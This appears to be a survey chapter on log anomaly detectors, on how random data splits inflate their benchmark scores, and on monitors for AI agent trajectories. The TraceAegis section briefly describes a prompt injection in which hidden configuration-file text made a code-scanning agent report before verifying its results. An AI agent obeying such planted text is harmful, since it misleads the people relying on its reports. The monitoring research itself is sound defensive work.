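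Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal HDFS sessions, less than 1% of the total. It raised 833 false alarms on 553,366 other normal sessions and missed 619 anomalies, for a reported F1 of 0.96. A much simpler model based only on how often one event followed another reached 0.94.

BGL was harder because many of its templates appear only during certain periods. After training on the first 10% of the log, DeepLog caught every anomaly but also flagged 38.2% of normal entries, and its F1 was 0.28. Du and colleagues then simulated a user who reported every false alarm and updated the network after each report. The false-positive rate fell to 1.1% and F1 rose to 0.93. The higher score therefore depends on someone identifying the false alarms.

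DeepLog also checks parameter values. For each template, a separate LSTM predicts the next set of values, including the time since the previous message, and DeepLog raises an alarm if the prediction error is unusually large. In a test on the cloud software OpenStack, Du and colleagues slowed the network twice, and DeepLog flagged both slowdowns. This approach suits durations and amounts, but it has no obvious equivalent for email addresses, because small numerical differences between them are meaningless.

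### What later log detectors changed

DeepLog's event numbers carry no meaning, so a slightly reworded message counts as a new event and can cause a false alarm. The detector in *LogAnomaly* (2019) represents each template by a vector calculated from its words. Ordinary word vectors tend to place "up" and "down" close together because the words appear in similar contexts, so LogAnomaly uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to keep opposites apart. When a new template appears between retrainings, LogAnomaly treats it as the most similar known one. Users therefore don't have to review every new template, which the paper describes as infeasible when there are many. But this matching could hide a new fault whose message resembles a routine one.

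LogAnomaly uses event counts as well as event order, because some counts should match, such as those of "open" and "close" messages. A missing "close" may be easier to notice in the counts than in the order, especially if other messages come between "open" and "close". The final decision resembles DeepLog's. The next event is considered normal if it is among the top *k* candidates or similar enough to one of them.

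LogRobust changes the training as well as the representation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data*, designed it after studying an online service at Microsoft, where changed log events made up 30.3% of the total by the eighth version. In data from two days about a month apart, more than 90% of the log sequences were new, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar sequence would have been useless there. A single added message, "Setting OCSSession as *", accounted for 84.2% of them.

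LogRobust represents events by semantic vectors and reads each session forwards and backwards. It classifies the whole session as normal or anomalous, giving more weight to events that matter more for the decision. Since it learns from labelled examples of both classes, it can learn that some unusual sessions are harmless. But it may miss types of anomaly that are absent from the training data, a disadvantage Du and colleagues raised about supervised detectors in general. When Zhang and colleagues inserted artificial changes into Hadoop logs, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.89 as the share of changes rose from 5% to 20%. On the Microsoft service, F1 was 0.84.

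PLELog is also a classifier but needs fewer labels. It estimates how likely each unlabelled session is to be anomalous and trains a recurrent network on these estimates. The network therefore also learns any systematic error in the estimates.

Masked-event detectors use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network learns to fill in hidden events from those on both sides, rather than predicting only the next event. LogBERT, which Hofman (2023) calls state-of-the-art, is an example. To check a session, the detector hides some of the session's events and counts how many fall outside the network's top candidates. Later events provide useful context, but waiting for them delays the alarm. Hofman also observes that state-of-the-art methods have difficulty when the content of log messages changes over time.

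Detectors based on large language models can read the messages as text. A developer can fine-tune a model on labelled logs or describe the task in a prompt and ask whether a record is abnormal. Prompting requires no training logs, but the model then has to rely on general knowledge of what errors look like. That knowledge can lead to misclassifications on a log such as BGL, where some messages with the severity level FATAL are labelled normal.

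The table below gives the F1 scores that the original papers reported for DeepLog, LogAnomaly, LogRobust and PLELog on HDFS and BGL. Le and Zhang later found that the models did not generalise well to other experimental settings.

| Detector | Learns from | Treats as abnormal | F1 on HDFS | F1 on BGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | Normal sessions | An event outside the top *g* | 0.96 | 0.28, or 0.93 with user feedback |
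| LogAnomaly | Normal sessions | An event outside the top *k* and unlike any of them | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| LogRobust | Labelled sessions of both kinds | A session that the classifier labels anomalous | 0.99 | Not reported |
| PLELog | Sessions with estimated labels | A session that the classifier labels anomalous | 0.96 | 0.98 |

### Three detectors for agent trajectories

Several recent systems apply related ideas to agents. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a recurrent network to reconstruct normal trajectories and match them to their tasks. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules about the order and content of tool calls from normal runs. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model on normal trajectories and deliberately damaged versions of them.

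| | Trajectory Guard | TraceAegis | TrajAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The task and a list of steps | Tool calls with their inputs and outputs | The instruction, reasoning, actions and results |
| Training data | 5,752 good trajectories | Normal runs of the same agent | About 57,000 trajectories, half of them damaged |
| Decision rule | Anomaly score beyond a threshold | Unfamiliar tool order or an unmet condition | The model writes a verdict and the number of the faulty step |
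| Abnormal test cases | Plans with one to three bad steps inserted by GPT-5, plus two outside collections | Malicious tasks or tool responses, and wrong pairings of request and tool | Trajectories with an error injected at one step and a rewritten continuation |

#### Trajectory Guard

Trajectory Guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds an approximate copy. An autoencoder trained on normal data usually rebuilds unfamiliar input less accurately than familiar input, so a larger error suggests a more unusual input. Trajectory Guard converts each step into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. A recurrent network processes the steps in order and compresses the whole trajectory into 128 numbers, and another network rebuilds an approximation of the original steps from those numbers.

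A separate branch compresses the user's task into 128 numbers too, so that the system can compare the plan with the task. Training minimises a combined loss:

*L* = *L*contrastive + 0.5 × *L*reconstruction

The contrastive part uses the task, its own trajectory and a trajectory from a different task. In its standard form, with *d* as the distance between two lists of numbers, it is

*L*contrastive = max(0, *d*(task, own trajectory) − *d*(task, other trajectory) + 1)

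The loss is zero once the other trajectory is at least one unit further from the task than the right one is. On validation data, the contrastive part alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction part alone gave 0.75, and the two together gave 0.92.

Advani had first tried averaging the steps of each trajectory and looking for outliers, but one bad step in a ten-step plan contributes only a tenth of the average. The best detector of this kind had an F1 of 0.69. Two others, at 0.55 and 0.53, did worse than flagging every trajectory, which would score 0.63 because 836 of the 1,836 trajectories in this test were abnormal.

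Advani created the abnormal plans by instructing GPT-5 to insert steps that looked plausible but did not belong. One normal plan for a telecom customer checks roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline. The corrupted version also searches for new applications and checks for tower maintenance. These extra steps don't fit the request but pose little danger. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on plans from Galileo, a collection of business tasks, and 0.94 on plans from AgentAlign, where the steps are structured tool calls.

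Advani also tested the system on 3,802 trajectories from the security benchmark RAS-Eval and 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of runs by groups of agents. Recall was 0.86 on RAS-Eval and 0.92 on Who&When. Both sets contain only abnormal cases, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a graphics processor, while the three language models that Advani called over the internet took between 557 and 735 milliseconds. One of these, Gemini Flash 1.5, was slightly more accurate on the synthetic plans, with an F1 of 0.95 against Trajectory Guard's 0.92. Trajectory Guard's accuracy falls as plans get longer, from an F1 of 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of more than ten. Advani attributes this to compressing every trajectory into 128 numbers, regardless of its length.

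#### TraceAegis

TraceAegis is closer to the system-call table, but it first simplifies the sequences. Liu, Ruan and colleagues demonstrate it on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent retrieves a list of symptom keywords (A1), asks which departments to recommend (A2) and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics (B) and psychiatry (M), and the agent may contact them in either order:

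A1 → A2 → B → M

A1 → A2 → M → B

TraceAegis learns from such pairs of runs that the order of B and M doesn't matter. It places them on the same level of a hierarchy and splits both runs into the same two units, A1 → A2 → B and A1 → A2 → M. The agent can choose from 18 departments, so runs that visit two of them could produce 306 different sequences but only 18 different units. TraceAegis therefore needs far fewer normal runs to cover the possibilities.

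A language model then writes the conditions for each unit. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the merged rule allows either symptom. For a new run, TraceAegis first checks whether each unit has occurred before. If so, a language model checks whether the conditions hold, and it can match different wordings such as "chest pain" and "chest discomfort". The check is lenient because one matching item in each set of conditions is enough.

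To test the system, Liu, Ruan and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of the hospital agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchasing requests. Half of the abnormal runs followed unfamiliar sequences caused by malicious tasks or tool responses. The other half followed familiar sequences but had the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The best F1 was 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. The reported scores are consistent with a test set that has equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. Flagging every run in such a set would give an F1 of 0.67.

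These results depend heavily on the language model that applies the rules. With Gemma-3-27B, the smallest of the five tested, F1 was 0.814 and 0.739. Removing the hierarchy lowered F1 for the hospital agent from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying the results. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 such changes to the sequence, a recall of 94.3%. Recall does not measure how many normal runs it would have flagged. All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow. An assistant that handles open-ended requests would often use its tools in a new but legitimate order, and TraceAegis would flag these runs.

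#### TrajAD

TrajAD resembles LogRobust more than DeepLog because it learns from both normal and abnormal examples. Liu, Zhang and colleagues started with successful trajectories from an existing collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments. For each trajectory, they chose a step, introduced an error and had a language model continue the run from there, so they knew where each error was without labeling it by hand.

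There are three kinds of error. In some trajectories, the agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool and fails the task. In others, it succeeds but wastes steps, for example by cleaning the same object twice. In the rest, it continues when the task is impossible or already complete. The resulting dataset, TrajBench, contains 31,742 damaged trajectories and the same number of originals. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of them and with its location in 94.5%.

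Liu, Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a trajectory and write a verdict. If the model finds an error, it also gives the number of the first faulty step, so the agent can return to just before that step and try again. No one has to set a threshold, but without one an operator can't easily reduce false alarms by accepting more missed anomalies.

On the 10% of trajectories reserved for testing, TrajAD had a macro-F1 of 0.82. This is the average of the F1 scores for the normal and anomalous classes, so flagging everything would score only 0.33. The same model without fine-tuning scored 0.70. TrajAD located the error correctly in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% without fine-tuning.

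Another test measured whether this skill transfers to unfamiliar tasks. A version trained without any of the simulated physical tasks reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 on them, compared with 0.84 for the version that had trained on them. It located errors less accurately, at 38.3% against 52.5%. Recognising that something was wrong therefore transferred better than finding where it went wrong, at least for errors produced by the same procedure.

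### Learned normality and written criteria

DeepLog, Trajectory Guard and the structural check in TraceAegis all compare new behaviour with past behaviour. An LLM judge instead uses a language model to check a trajectory against a written criterion, such as "flag any run that sends company data to a recipient the user did not ask for".

In the payroll example, a judge with access to the user's instruction may recognise the leak even if no agent has leaked data before, and it can still accept an external email that the user requested. A detector trained only on internal emails would treat both as unusual if its events include the type of recipient. A detector trained on many external emails may accept both.

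A written criterion doesn't include everything that is normal in a particular organisation. Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested language models both alone and with TraceAegis's rules, which are learned from normal runs. In the purchasing scenario, GPT-OSS-120B alone caught 134 of the 150 runs with malicious tasks or tool responses, but only 13 of the 150 with the wrong content. Many of the wrong-content runs sent a request to the wrong division, for example by treating a supplier audit as equipment. Such a run doesn't look suspicious to a reader who doesn't know how the company divides its purchasing. With the rules, the same model caught 130 of the 150 wrong-content runs.

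Test results for a detector that learns from past behaviour depend on how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. If the training set includes near-copies of the test sessions or events from a later period, the detector faces less new behaviour than it would in use, and its false-positive rate will look too low. If the training set contains unnoticed anomalies, the detector learns to accept them and may miss similar ones.

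The choice of threshold can also make such a detector's test results look better. Advani trained Trajectory Guard only on good trajectories but chose its threshold using anomalies that GPT-5 had generated in the same way as the test anomalies. The threshold therefore suits that kind of anomaly and a roughly equal mix of good and bad plans. An operator facing a new kind of failure would have neither advantage.

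Supervised verifiers such as TrajAD can learn how the benchmark's creators made the anomalies. In TrajBench, a language model wrote the ending of each damaged trajectory, while the normal ones came from an existing collection. A verifier could learn to recognise the difference in style, and the test on unfamiliar tasks would not reveal this because its anomalies were made the same way. Pairing normal and damaged versions creates another risk. Liu, Zhang and colleagues held out 10% of each task's samples for testing, and unless they kept pairs together, about nine in ten test trajectories would have their counterpart in the training data.

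A judge that has not been trained on the benchmark cannot gain from a poor split in this way. Its score can still be too high if its developers adjusted the prompt after seeing the test cases, or if the benchmark was public when the underlying model was trained. Synthetic anomalies are also a problem for judges, because a step that one language model inserted because it was illogical may be easy for another to spot. Advani acknowledges that relying on GPT-5 for the anomalies risks circularity.

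A judge's score also depends on whether its prompt uses the same criterion as the benchmark's labels. A judge prompted to look for danger may reasonably pass the telecom plan that checks for tower maintenance, but this is scored as a missed anomaly. Prompting the judge to look for irrelevant steps instead would raise its score without making it any better at recognising unsafe actions.

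## Random splits and inflated scores on log benchmarks

Researchers use test scores to estimate how well a detector will work on future logs. The estimate is too high if training or preprocessing used information that an operator would not have before those logs were written. This is called data leakage. In log research, it often comes from a random split, in which the researcher shuffles the sessions or windows before dividing them into training and test data. A chronological split keeps them in order, so all the training data come before all the test data.

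### Six sessions split three ways

Suppose a storage program writes the six short sessions below. After session 3, its developers release an update that adds a "sync" message whenever the program saves a file.

| Session | Events | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, write, close | Normal |
| 2 | open, write, error | Anomalous |
| 3 | open, write, close | Normal |
| 4 | open, write, sync, close | Normal |
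| 5 | open, write, sync, close | Normal |
| 6 | open, write, error | Anomalous |

A simple detector stores the normal training sessions and flags any session that doesn't exactly match one of them. With a chronological split, it is trained on sessions 1 to 3 and tested on sessions 4 to 6. Because "sync" does not appear in the training sessions, the detector flags all three test sessions. One alarm is correct and two are false, which gives an F1 of 0.50.

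Now suppose that shuffling puts sessions 1, 2 and 4 in the training set and sessions 3, 5 and 6 in the test set. Session 3 is a copy of session 1, and session 5 is a copy of session 4. The detector passes both, flags only session 6 and gets an F1 of 1.00. The detector is the same as before, but its training set now contains the "sync" message and a copy of every normal test session.

A chronological split prevents the detector from training on later sessions, but it doesn't remove copies. Session 6 repeats session 2, so a supervised detector trained on session 2 could still recognise session 6 as a match. A group-disjoint split prevents this by keeping identical sessions on the same side, but the result then depends heavily on which group is in the test set. The detector catches both anomalies if that group is sessions 2 and 6, but raises two false alarms if it is sessions 4 and 5, which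 contain no anomalies.

Sliding windows make shuffling even riskier because neighbouring windows overlap, so a random split can put the same log lines in both training and test data.

### Five detectors on shuffled and ordered logs

Le and Zhang measured the effect of shuffling on DeepLog, LogAnomaly, PLELog, LogRobust and a convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies whole sessions. LogRobust and the CNN are supervised, and the other three need few or no labelled anomalies. For this test, they divided BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird into one-hour windows and used about 80% of the data for training. They left out HDFS, saying it has no timestamps, although its raw lines do include times.

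The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. The last row shows the F1 score from flagging every window, calculated from the share of anomalies in each test set.

| Detector | BGL, random | BGL, chronological | Spirit, random | Spirit, chronological | Thunderbird, random | Thunderbird, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.927 | 0.426 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 0.369 | 0.333 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.931 | 0.483 | 0.937 | 0.609 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
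| PLELog | 0.949 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 0.841 | 0.414 | 0.400 |
| LogRobust | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| CNN | 0.978 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.933 | 0.941 |
| Flagging everything | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.58 | about 0.37 | 0.33 |

#### BGL

The clearest evidence comes from BGL, where the random and chronological test sets have almost the same share of anomalies. DeepLog's F1 fell from 0.927 with the random split to 0.426 with the chronological one. Its recall rose from 0.903 to 0.988, so the whole loss came from false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 6 of 593 normal windows with the random split and about 456 of 810 with the chronological one. The later part of the log contains templates that don't appear in the earlier part, and DeepLog flags every unknown template as abnormal. Shuffling hides this weakness because it spreads the new templates over the training and test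 sets.

LogRobust's score fell much less, from 0.981 to 0.967. Le and Zhang credit its labelled training data and semantic vectors. Where they split the log may also have helped. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* gives the number of distinct lines in the later part of BGL that never occur in the earlier part, once hexadecimal values and numbers above 10 are replaced with placeholders.

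| Share of BGL used for training | New among distinct normal test lines | New among distinct abnormal test lines |
|---|---|---|
| First 60% | 44,287 of 45,732 (97%) | 2,219 of 2,236 (99%) |
| First 80% | 9,987 of 11,705 (85%) | 91 of 1,069 (9%) |

When 80% of the log is used for training, most distinct normal lines in the test set are new, but most distinct abnormal lines also appear in the training data. This split is much harder for a detector that flags anything new than for one that has learned what the anomalies look like. When only 60% is used, nearly all the abnormal lines are new too, so LogRobust might have lost far more with the earlier cutoff.

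#### Spirit

DeepLog's F1 also fell sharply on Spirit, from 0.929 to 0.609, but the two test sets contain very different shares of anomalies. Le and Zhang list 41% for the random test set and 82% for the chronological one. These labels appear to be swapped. Shuffling should give the training and test sets similar shares, but the row with similar shares, 81.0% and 81.7%, is labelled chronological.

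DeepLog's results support this reading. In the chronological test it detected every anomaly, with a precision of 0.438 and a specificity of 0.090. These figures fit a test set with 71 anomalies in 172 windows (41%), but not one with 192 anomalies in 235 windows. Abnormal lines are also rare late in the excerpt. Of the 764,890 that *A layered architecture* counts, only 2,041 are in the last fifth.

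Flagging everything as anomalous therefore gives an F1 of 0.90 in the random test and 0.58 in the chronological one. DeepLog scored only about 0.03 above this floor in both, so nearly all of its drop in F1 comes from the change in the share of anomalies. The order of the data also made some difference, since DeepLog's specificity fell from 0.386 to 0.090. PLELog's decline is also real, because its recall fell from 0.974 to 0.767 and its specificity from 0.818 to 0.690, and neither measure depends directly on the share of anomalies.

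#### Thunderbird

Thunderbird provides much weaker evidence because its test sets contain only about 40 windows. The chronological test set has 40, 8 of them anomalous. DeepLog flagged all 40, so its F1 of 0.333 is exactly the floor. It also flagged nearly everything with the random split, so the small difference between its two scores mostly reflects the different mix of normal and anomalous windows. The CNN caught all 8 anomalies and raised one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.941. Missing a single anomaly would have reduced its recall by 0.125. Eight anomalies are too few to establish strong performance, although Le and Zhang cite the supervised models' scores of around 0.94 as a sign of it.

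### Window length, class balance and noise

Le and Zhang also varied the length of the windows, keeping the data in chronological order. On BGL, LogAnomaly's F1 fell from 0.483 with one-hour windows to 0.299 with windows of 100 messages, even though its recall rose from 0.798 to 0.985 and its specificity barely changed (0.551 and 0.562). F1 fell because only 8.7% of the shorter windows were anomalous, compared with 17.4% of the one-hour windows, so a larger share of the alarms were false.

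The effect is stronger on Thunderbird, where only 27 of the 19,919 test windows of 100 messages were anomalous. LogRobust detected all 27 and flagged 0.3% of the normal windows, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false. Its F1 was 0.482, compared with 0.947 on one-hour windows from the same log.

By contrast, all five detectors had F1 scores between 0.994 and 1.000 when BGL was grouped by machine. Le and Zhang suggest that events from the same machine are more closely related and therefore easier to model. However, they list this as a random split, and 45.5% of the test sessions were anomalous, so flagging every session would give an F1 score of 0.63. DeepLog's score rose from 0.426 to 0.998 with the new grouping, but the data was also shuffled and the share of anomalies was higher.

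Le and Zhang studied class balance directly by removing sessions to create datasets in which 0.1% to 15% of sessions were anomalous. On HDFS, DeepLog's specificity was 0.997 when 0.5% of sessions were anomalous and 0.994 when 15% were, but its precision rose from 0.562 to 0.962 and its F1 from 0.690 to 0.978. For this reason, they recommend reporting specificity as well. Their BGL results are harder to interpret, because DeepLog's precision, recall and specificity in the 0.1% setting are consistent only with a test set in which about 7.6% of windows were anomalous.

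Wrong labels in the training data hurt the supervised detectors most. With 1% of the HDFS training data mislabelled, LogRobust's F1 fell by 37.2% and the CNN's by 36.2%. With 10% mislabelled, their F1 scores were 0.161 and 0.263 respectively. LogAnomaly, which trains on normal sessions, fell only from 0.915 to 0.897 when anomalies made up 1% of its training data. Le and Zhang attribute the effect partly to the many duplicates in HDFS, since one wrong label can affect how a detector treats every identical session.

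The choice of parser could also change which detector scored higher. On chronological BGL, LogRobust scored higher than the CNN with Drain (0.967 against 0.908) but lower with IPLoM (0.833 against 0.948). On Spirit with the parser AEL, DeepLog and LogAnomaly both flagged every window, which gave them a specificity of zero, but they still reached an F1 of 0.584.

### Copies of test sessions in the training data

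Chronological splits test whether a detector can cope with later data, but they don't show how much of its score comes from memorising repeated sessions. Xiao and colleagues found that the 575,061 sessions in HDFS have only 589 different count vectors, and that 99.96% of sessions share their vector with at least one other. 98.09% also share their full event sequence with another session. In BGL, divided into 47,479 windows of 100 lines, 88.86% of windows share a count vector with another window and 72.96% share a full sequence.

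After a random split with 70% for training, 99.95% of HDFS test sessions had the same count vector as a training session. The test set contains about 172,500 sessions, so fewer than 100 had a count vector not seen in training. A detector could misclassify all of these and still get an almost perfect score.

Xiao and colleagues then tested six supervised combinations of representation and classifier, using the same settings throughout. Three used count vectors, one used the order of events and two used semantic vectors. The classifiers were logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM and XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. For HDFS, they compared the random split with a group-disjoint split, which put all sessions with the same count vector on the same side. For BGL, they compared the random split with a chronological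 split that trained on the first 70% of windows.

The table gives the average precision over five runs. A random ranking would score about 0.10 on BGL and between 0.03 and 0.07 on HDFS, depending on the split.

| Input and classifier | HDFS, random | HDFS, group-disjoint | BGL, random | BGL, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
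| Counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Semantic, logistic regression | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
| Semantic, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

Every method did worse without the random split, and their ranking changed. On HDFS, logistic regression with count vectors moved from fifth place to first, while XGBoost with semantic vectors fell from a tie for first place to last. On BGL, XGBoost with semantic vectors became the best by a wide margin. Four methods scored within 0.001 of each other on shuffled HDFS, so a researcher who compared them only there could not have told which would handle unfamiliar sessions.

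However, the exact ranking of methods on group-disjoint HDFS is uncertain, because the standard deviations over the five runs (0.103 to 0.235) are larger than many of the differences between methods. Some groups are much bigger than others, so the test set contained from 13% to 31% of the sessions, and the share of those that were anomalous ranged from 2.51% to 6.99%. As in the six-session example, the result depends on which groups are in the test set.

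These supervised methods' scores also fell far more on chronologically split BGL than LogRobust's did in Le and Zhang's test. The results aren't directly comparable, because Le and Zhang used one-hour windows, split the log at a later point and measured F1 instead of average precision. LogRobust also uses word vectors from a model trained on outside text, while Xiao and colleagues trained their word vectors only on the templates in the earlier part of the log. Supervision alone therefore doesn't protect a detector from changes in the log.

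Hadadi (2025), in *Automated Log Analysis*, isolated the effect of repetition differently, by removing from the test set every sequence that also occurs in the training set. This made little difference to some detectors. On ADFA-U, a dataset of attacks, the CNN's F1 fell only from 0.707 to 0.685. The F1 of NeuralLog, which reads log messages without parsing them, fell further on the same dataset, from 0.599 to 0.433, and LogCluster's fell from 0.759 to 0.519 on a version of HDFS with artificially altered sessions. Repetition therefore raises some methods' scores more than others', which distorts comparisons between them.

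The same problem occurs outside logs. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, found it in ADBench, a standard collection of 47 tables for testing anomaly detectors. ADBench's official code enlarges the twelve smallest datasets by duplicating samples before splitting them into training and test sets, so most test samples in these datasets have an exact copy in the training data.

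### Leakage through preprocessing

Information can leak even if the classifier never trains on a test session. Semantic detectors first build a numerical representation of the templates, and researchers sometimes use the whole log for this step. This uses no test labels, but the representation then includes words that first appeared after the training period.

Xiao and colleagues avoided this in their main BGL test by building the representation from the 1,524 templates known at the cut. When they rebuilt it from all 2,746 templates, the average precision of semantic XGBoost rose from 0.676 to 0.796. An operator could not get this improvement, because the extra templates appear only after the cut. On HDFS, the semantic methods had access to all templates in both the random and group-disjoint tests, so even their group-disjoint scores may be somewhat too high.

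A second experiment trained semantic XGBoost on one system and tested it on the other. Templates from the target system could enter the representation in two ways, through the templates used to learn word vectors and through the inverse document frequency (IDF), which gives rare words more weight.

| Templates for word vectors | Templates for IDF | HDFS to BGL | BGL to HDFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training system only | Training system | 0.191 | 0.089 |
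| Training system only | Target system | 0.187 | 0.132 |
| Both systems | Training system | 0.297 | 0.039 |
| Both systems | Target system | 0.325 | 0.142 |

When the detector used only HDFS templates, 91.7% of BGL's templates contained no known word and became vectors of zeros. Whole windows also became zeros in 67.3% of cases, which made them indistinguishable from one another. Adding BGL's templates gave the missing words a representation and raised average precision from 0.191 to 0.325. The size of this gain is uncertain because the standard deviations were 0.107 and 0.159. In the other direction, from BGL to HDFS, adding HDFS templates for the word vectors alone reduced average precision from 0.089 to 0.039.

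Using target data in this way can be legitimate. A company installing a detector on a new system could first collect some of that system's logs and build the representation from them without labelling them. The higher score is misleading only if readers take it as performance on a system whose logs the developers had no access to, or if the templates come from messages the system writes after the detector goes into use.

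### When normal behaviour changes

A single chronological split tests a detector on only one stretch of time. Xiao and colleagues repeated their BGL test with four split points, each time testing on the next 10% of the log.

| Part of BGL used for testing | Anomalous windows | Counts, XGBoost | Semantic, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 1.3% | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 60–70% | 10.8% | 0.376 | 0.663 |
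| 70–80% | 13.2% | 0.588 | 0.760 |
| 80–90% | 5.9% | 0.332 | 0.776 |

In the earliest period, XGBoost with count vectors did very well and beat the semantic version. In the next period, its average precision fell by more than half, although it had more training data. Testing only on the first period would suggest that counts work better and that performance declines little over time.

Ordering the data by time doesn't always lower scores. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software*, Wijesinghe and Hemmati (2023) tested detectors on two months of logs from a small industrial service that handles about a hundred requests a day. They trained on one fifth of the data at a time. LogAnomaly's F1 rose from 0.703 with random splits to 0.772 with time-based ones, and DeepLog's rose to 0.770. LogBERT, the masked-event detector, did much worse. On HDFS, they report that every detector scored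 lower with time-based splits, though LogBERT only fell from 0.875 to 0.855.

Wijesinghe and Hemmati suggest that a fifth of the industrial log was enough for LogAnomaly and DeepLog to learn normal behaviour. Chance is another possible explanation, because the service had few anomalies, of only four types, and the time-based results average four test sets while the random ones average five. LogAnomaly's score also varied with the amount of training data, reaching 1.00 with 60% of the log and falling with 80%. LogBERT's small decline on HDFS is easier to explain, because that log covers less than 39 hours of highly repetitive activity and later sessions mostly repeat earlier ones even when the data are in chronological order.

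Yu (2025), in *CAShift*, argues that earlier studies concentrated on changes over time and neglected others that are typical of cloud systems. The CAShift dataset covers three of these: a change of application, a new software version and a different cloud architecture. It also includes 20 attack scenarios, so researchers can test whether a detector still finds attacks after normal behaviour has changed. A chronological split of BGL cannot be used to test this, because it contains only the changes that occurred on one supercomputer over 214 days.

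### Is it too harsh to remove every repeat?

Faults recur in real systems, so a detector that recognises familiar ones is useful. *A layered architecture* describes a log from a cloud provider's disk controllers in which only 28 of the 196,820 abnormal lines are distinct. An operator of this system would mostly see anomalies that have occurred before. A group-disjoint test would exclude all of these repeats and could make a useful detector look poor.

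Logs from other systems repeat much less. In the Microsoft service that Zhang and colleagues studied, more than 90% of log sequences were new after about a month. HDFS is also unusual because its logs come from benchmark workloads, which probably repeat more than ordinary users' work. A random split is realistic only if future logs contain the same patterns as the training data, which is nearly true for the disk controllers but far from true for the Microsoft service.

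A chronological split is usually better for estimating performance on a particular system. It keeps the repeats that occurred later but gives the detector no advance knowledge of new events. A group-disjoint split measures only how the detector handles patterns it has never encountered. That matters because exact repeats don't require a sophisticated model. A program can store the verdict on each known session and look it up, as Hadadi's FlexLog detector and some other recent systems do to save time.

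Reporting results for familiar and new patterns separately would satisfy both sides. Suppose 90% of the anomalies in a test set are repeats, and a detector catches 99% of these but only 40% of the new ones. Its overall recall is 0.93, even though it misses most new anomalies. If the share of repeats later falls to 50%, recall drops to about 0.70 although the detector hasn't changed. Xiao and colleagues recommend that studies with random splits report the share of test patterns that also occur in the training data. An operator could use that figure and the two separate scores to estimate performance on a system with more or less repetition.

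### Time-ordered splits in recent studies

Chronological splits are not new. According to Le and Zhang, the original studies of DeepLog, LogRobust, PLELog and the CNN model ordered their data by time, while the original LogAnomaly study shuffled it. But published descriptions can be hard to interpret, and Wijesinghe and Hemmati state that the original DeepLog study used random sampling instead.

Adoption of stricter splits was still uneven in 2025 and 2026. Hadadi reported all main results on test sets that contained no sequences from the training data, and Xiao and colleagues studied the choice of split itself. In November 2026, however, *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* still treated shuffling as one of several preprocessing options and noted that many studies don't report whether they shuffled their data.

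In *LogSemFuse*, Jabri, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted sessions by time, trained on the earliest 70%, used the next 10% to choose settings and tested on the last 20%. Their system adds rules and a language model's judgements to an existing detector. With these additions, all four detectors they tested on BGL had an F1 of 1.00.

Ordering the sessions doesn't by itself rule out leakage in this test. Jabri and colleagues grouped BGL by machine, and one machine's messages can span much of the log's 214 days. If they sorted sessions by first message, a training session could contain messages from after the test sessions began. The base rate is also high, with 65.8% of all BGL sessions anomalous. LogBERT on its own had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1.00, which is what flagging every session would give if the test set had the same share of anomalies. Le and Zhang avoided overlapping sessions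 in their chronological tests by splitting the raw log lines by time before grouping them into windows.

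## Shared tasks and repeated identities in agent-trajectory benchmarks

Two runs of an agent seldom match word for word, so exact copies are less of a problem in agent benchmarks than in the HDFS log. But researchers usually write a limited set of tasks and record many runs of each, so a random split puts runs of the same task in both the training and test data. A monitor can then score well by recognising the task, much as a log detector can by recognising a repeated session.

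### How researchers build agent datasets

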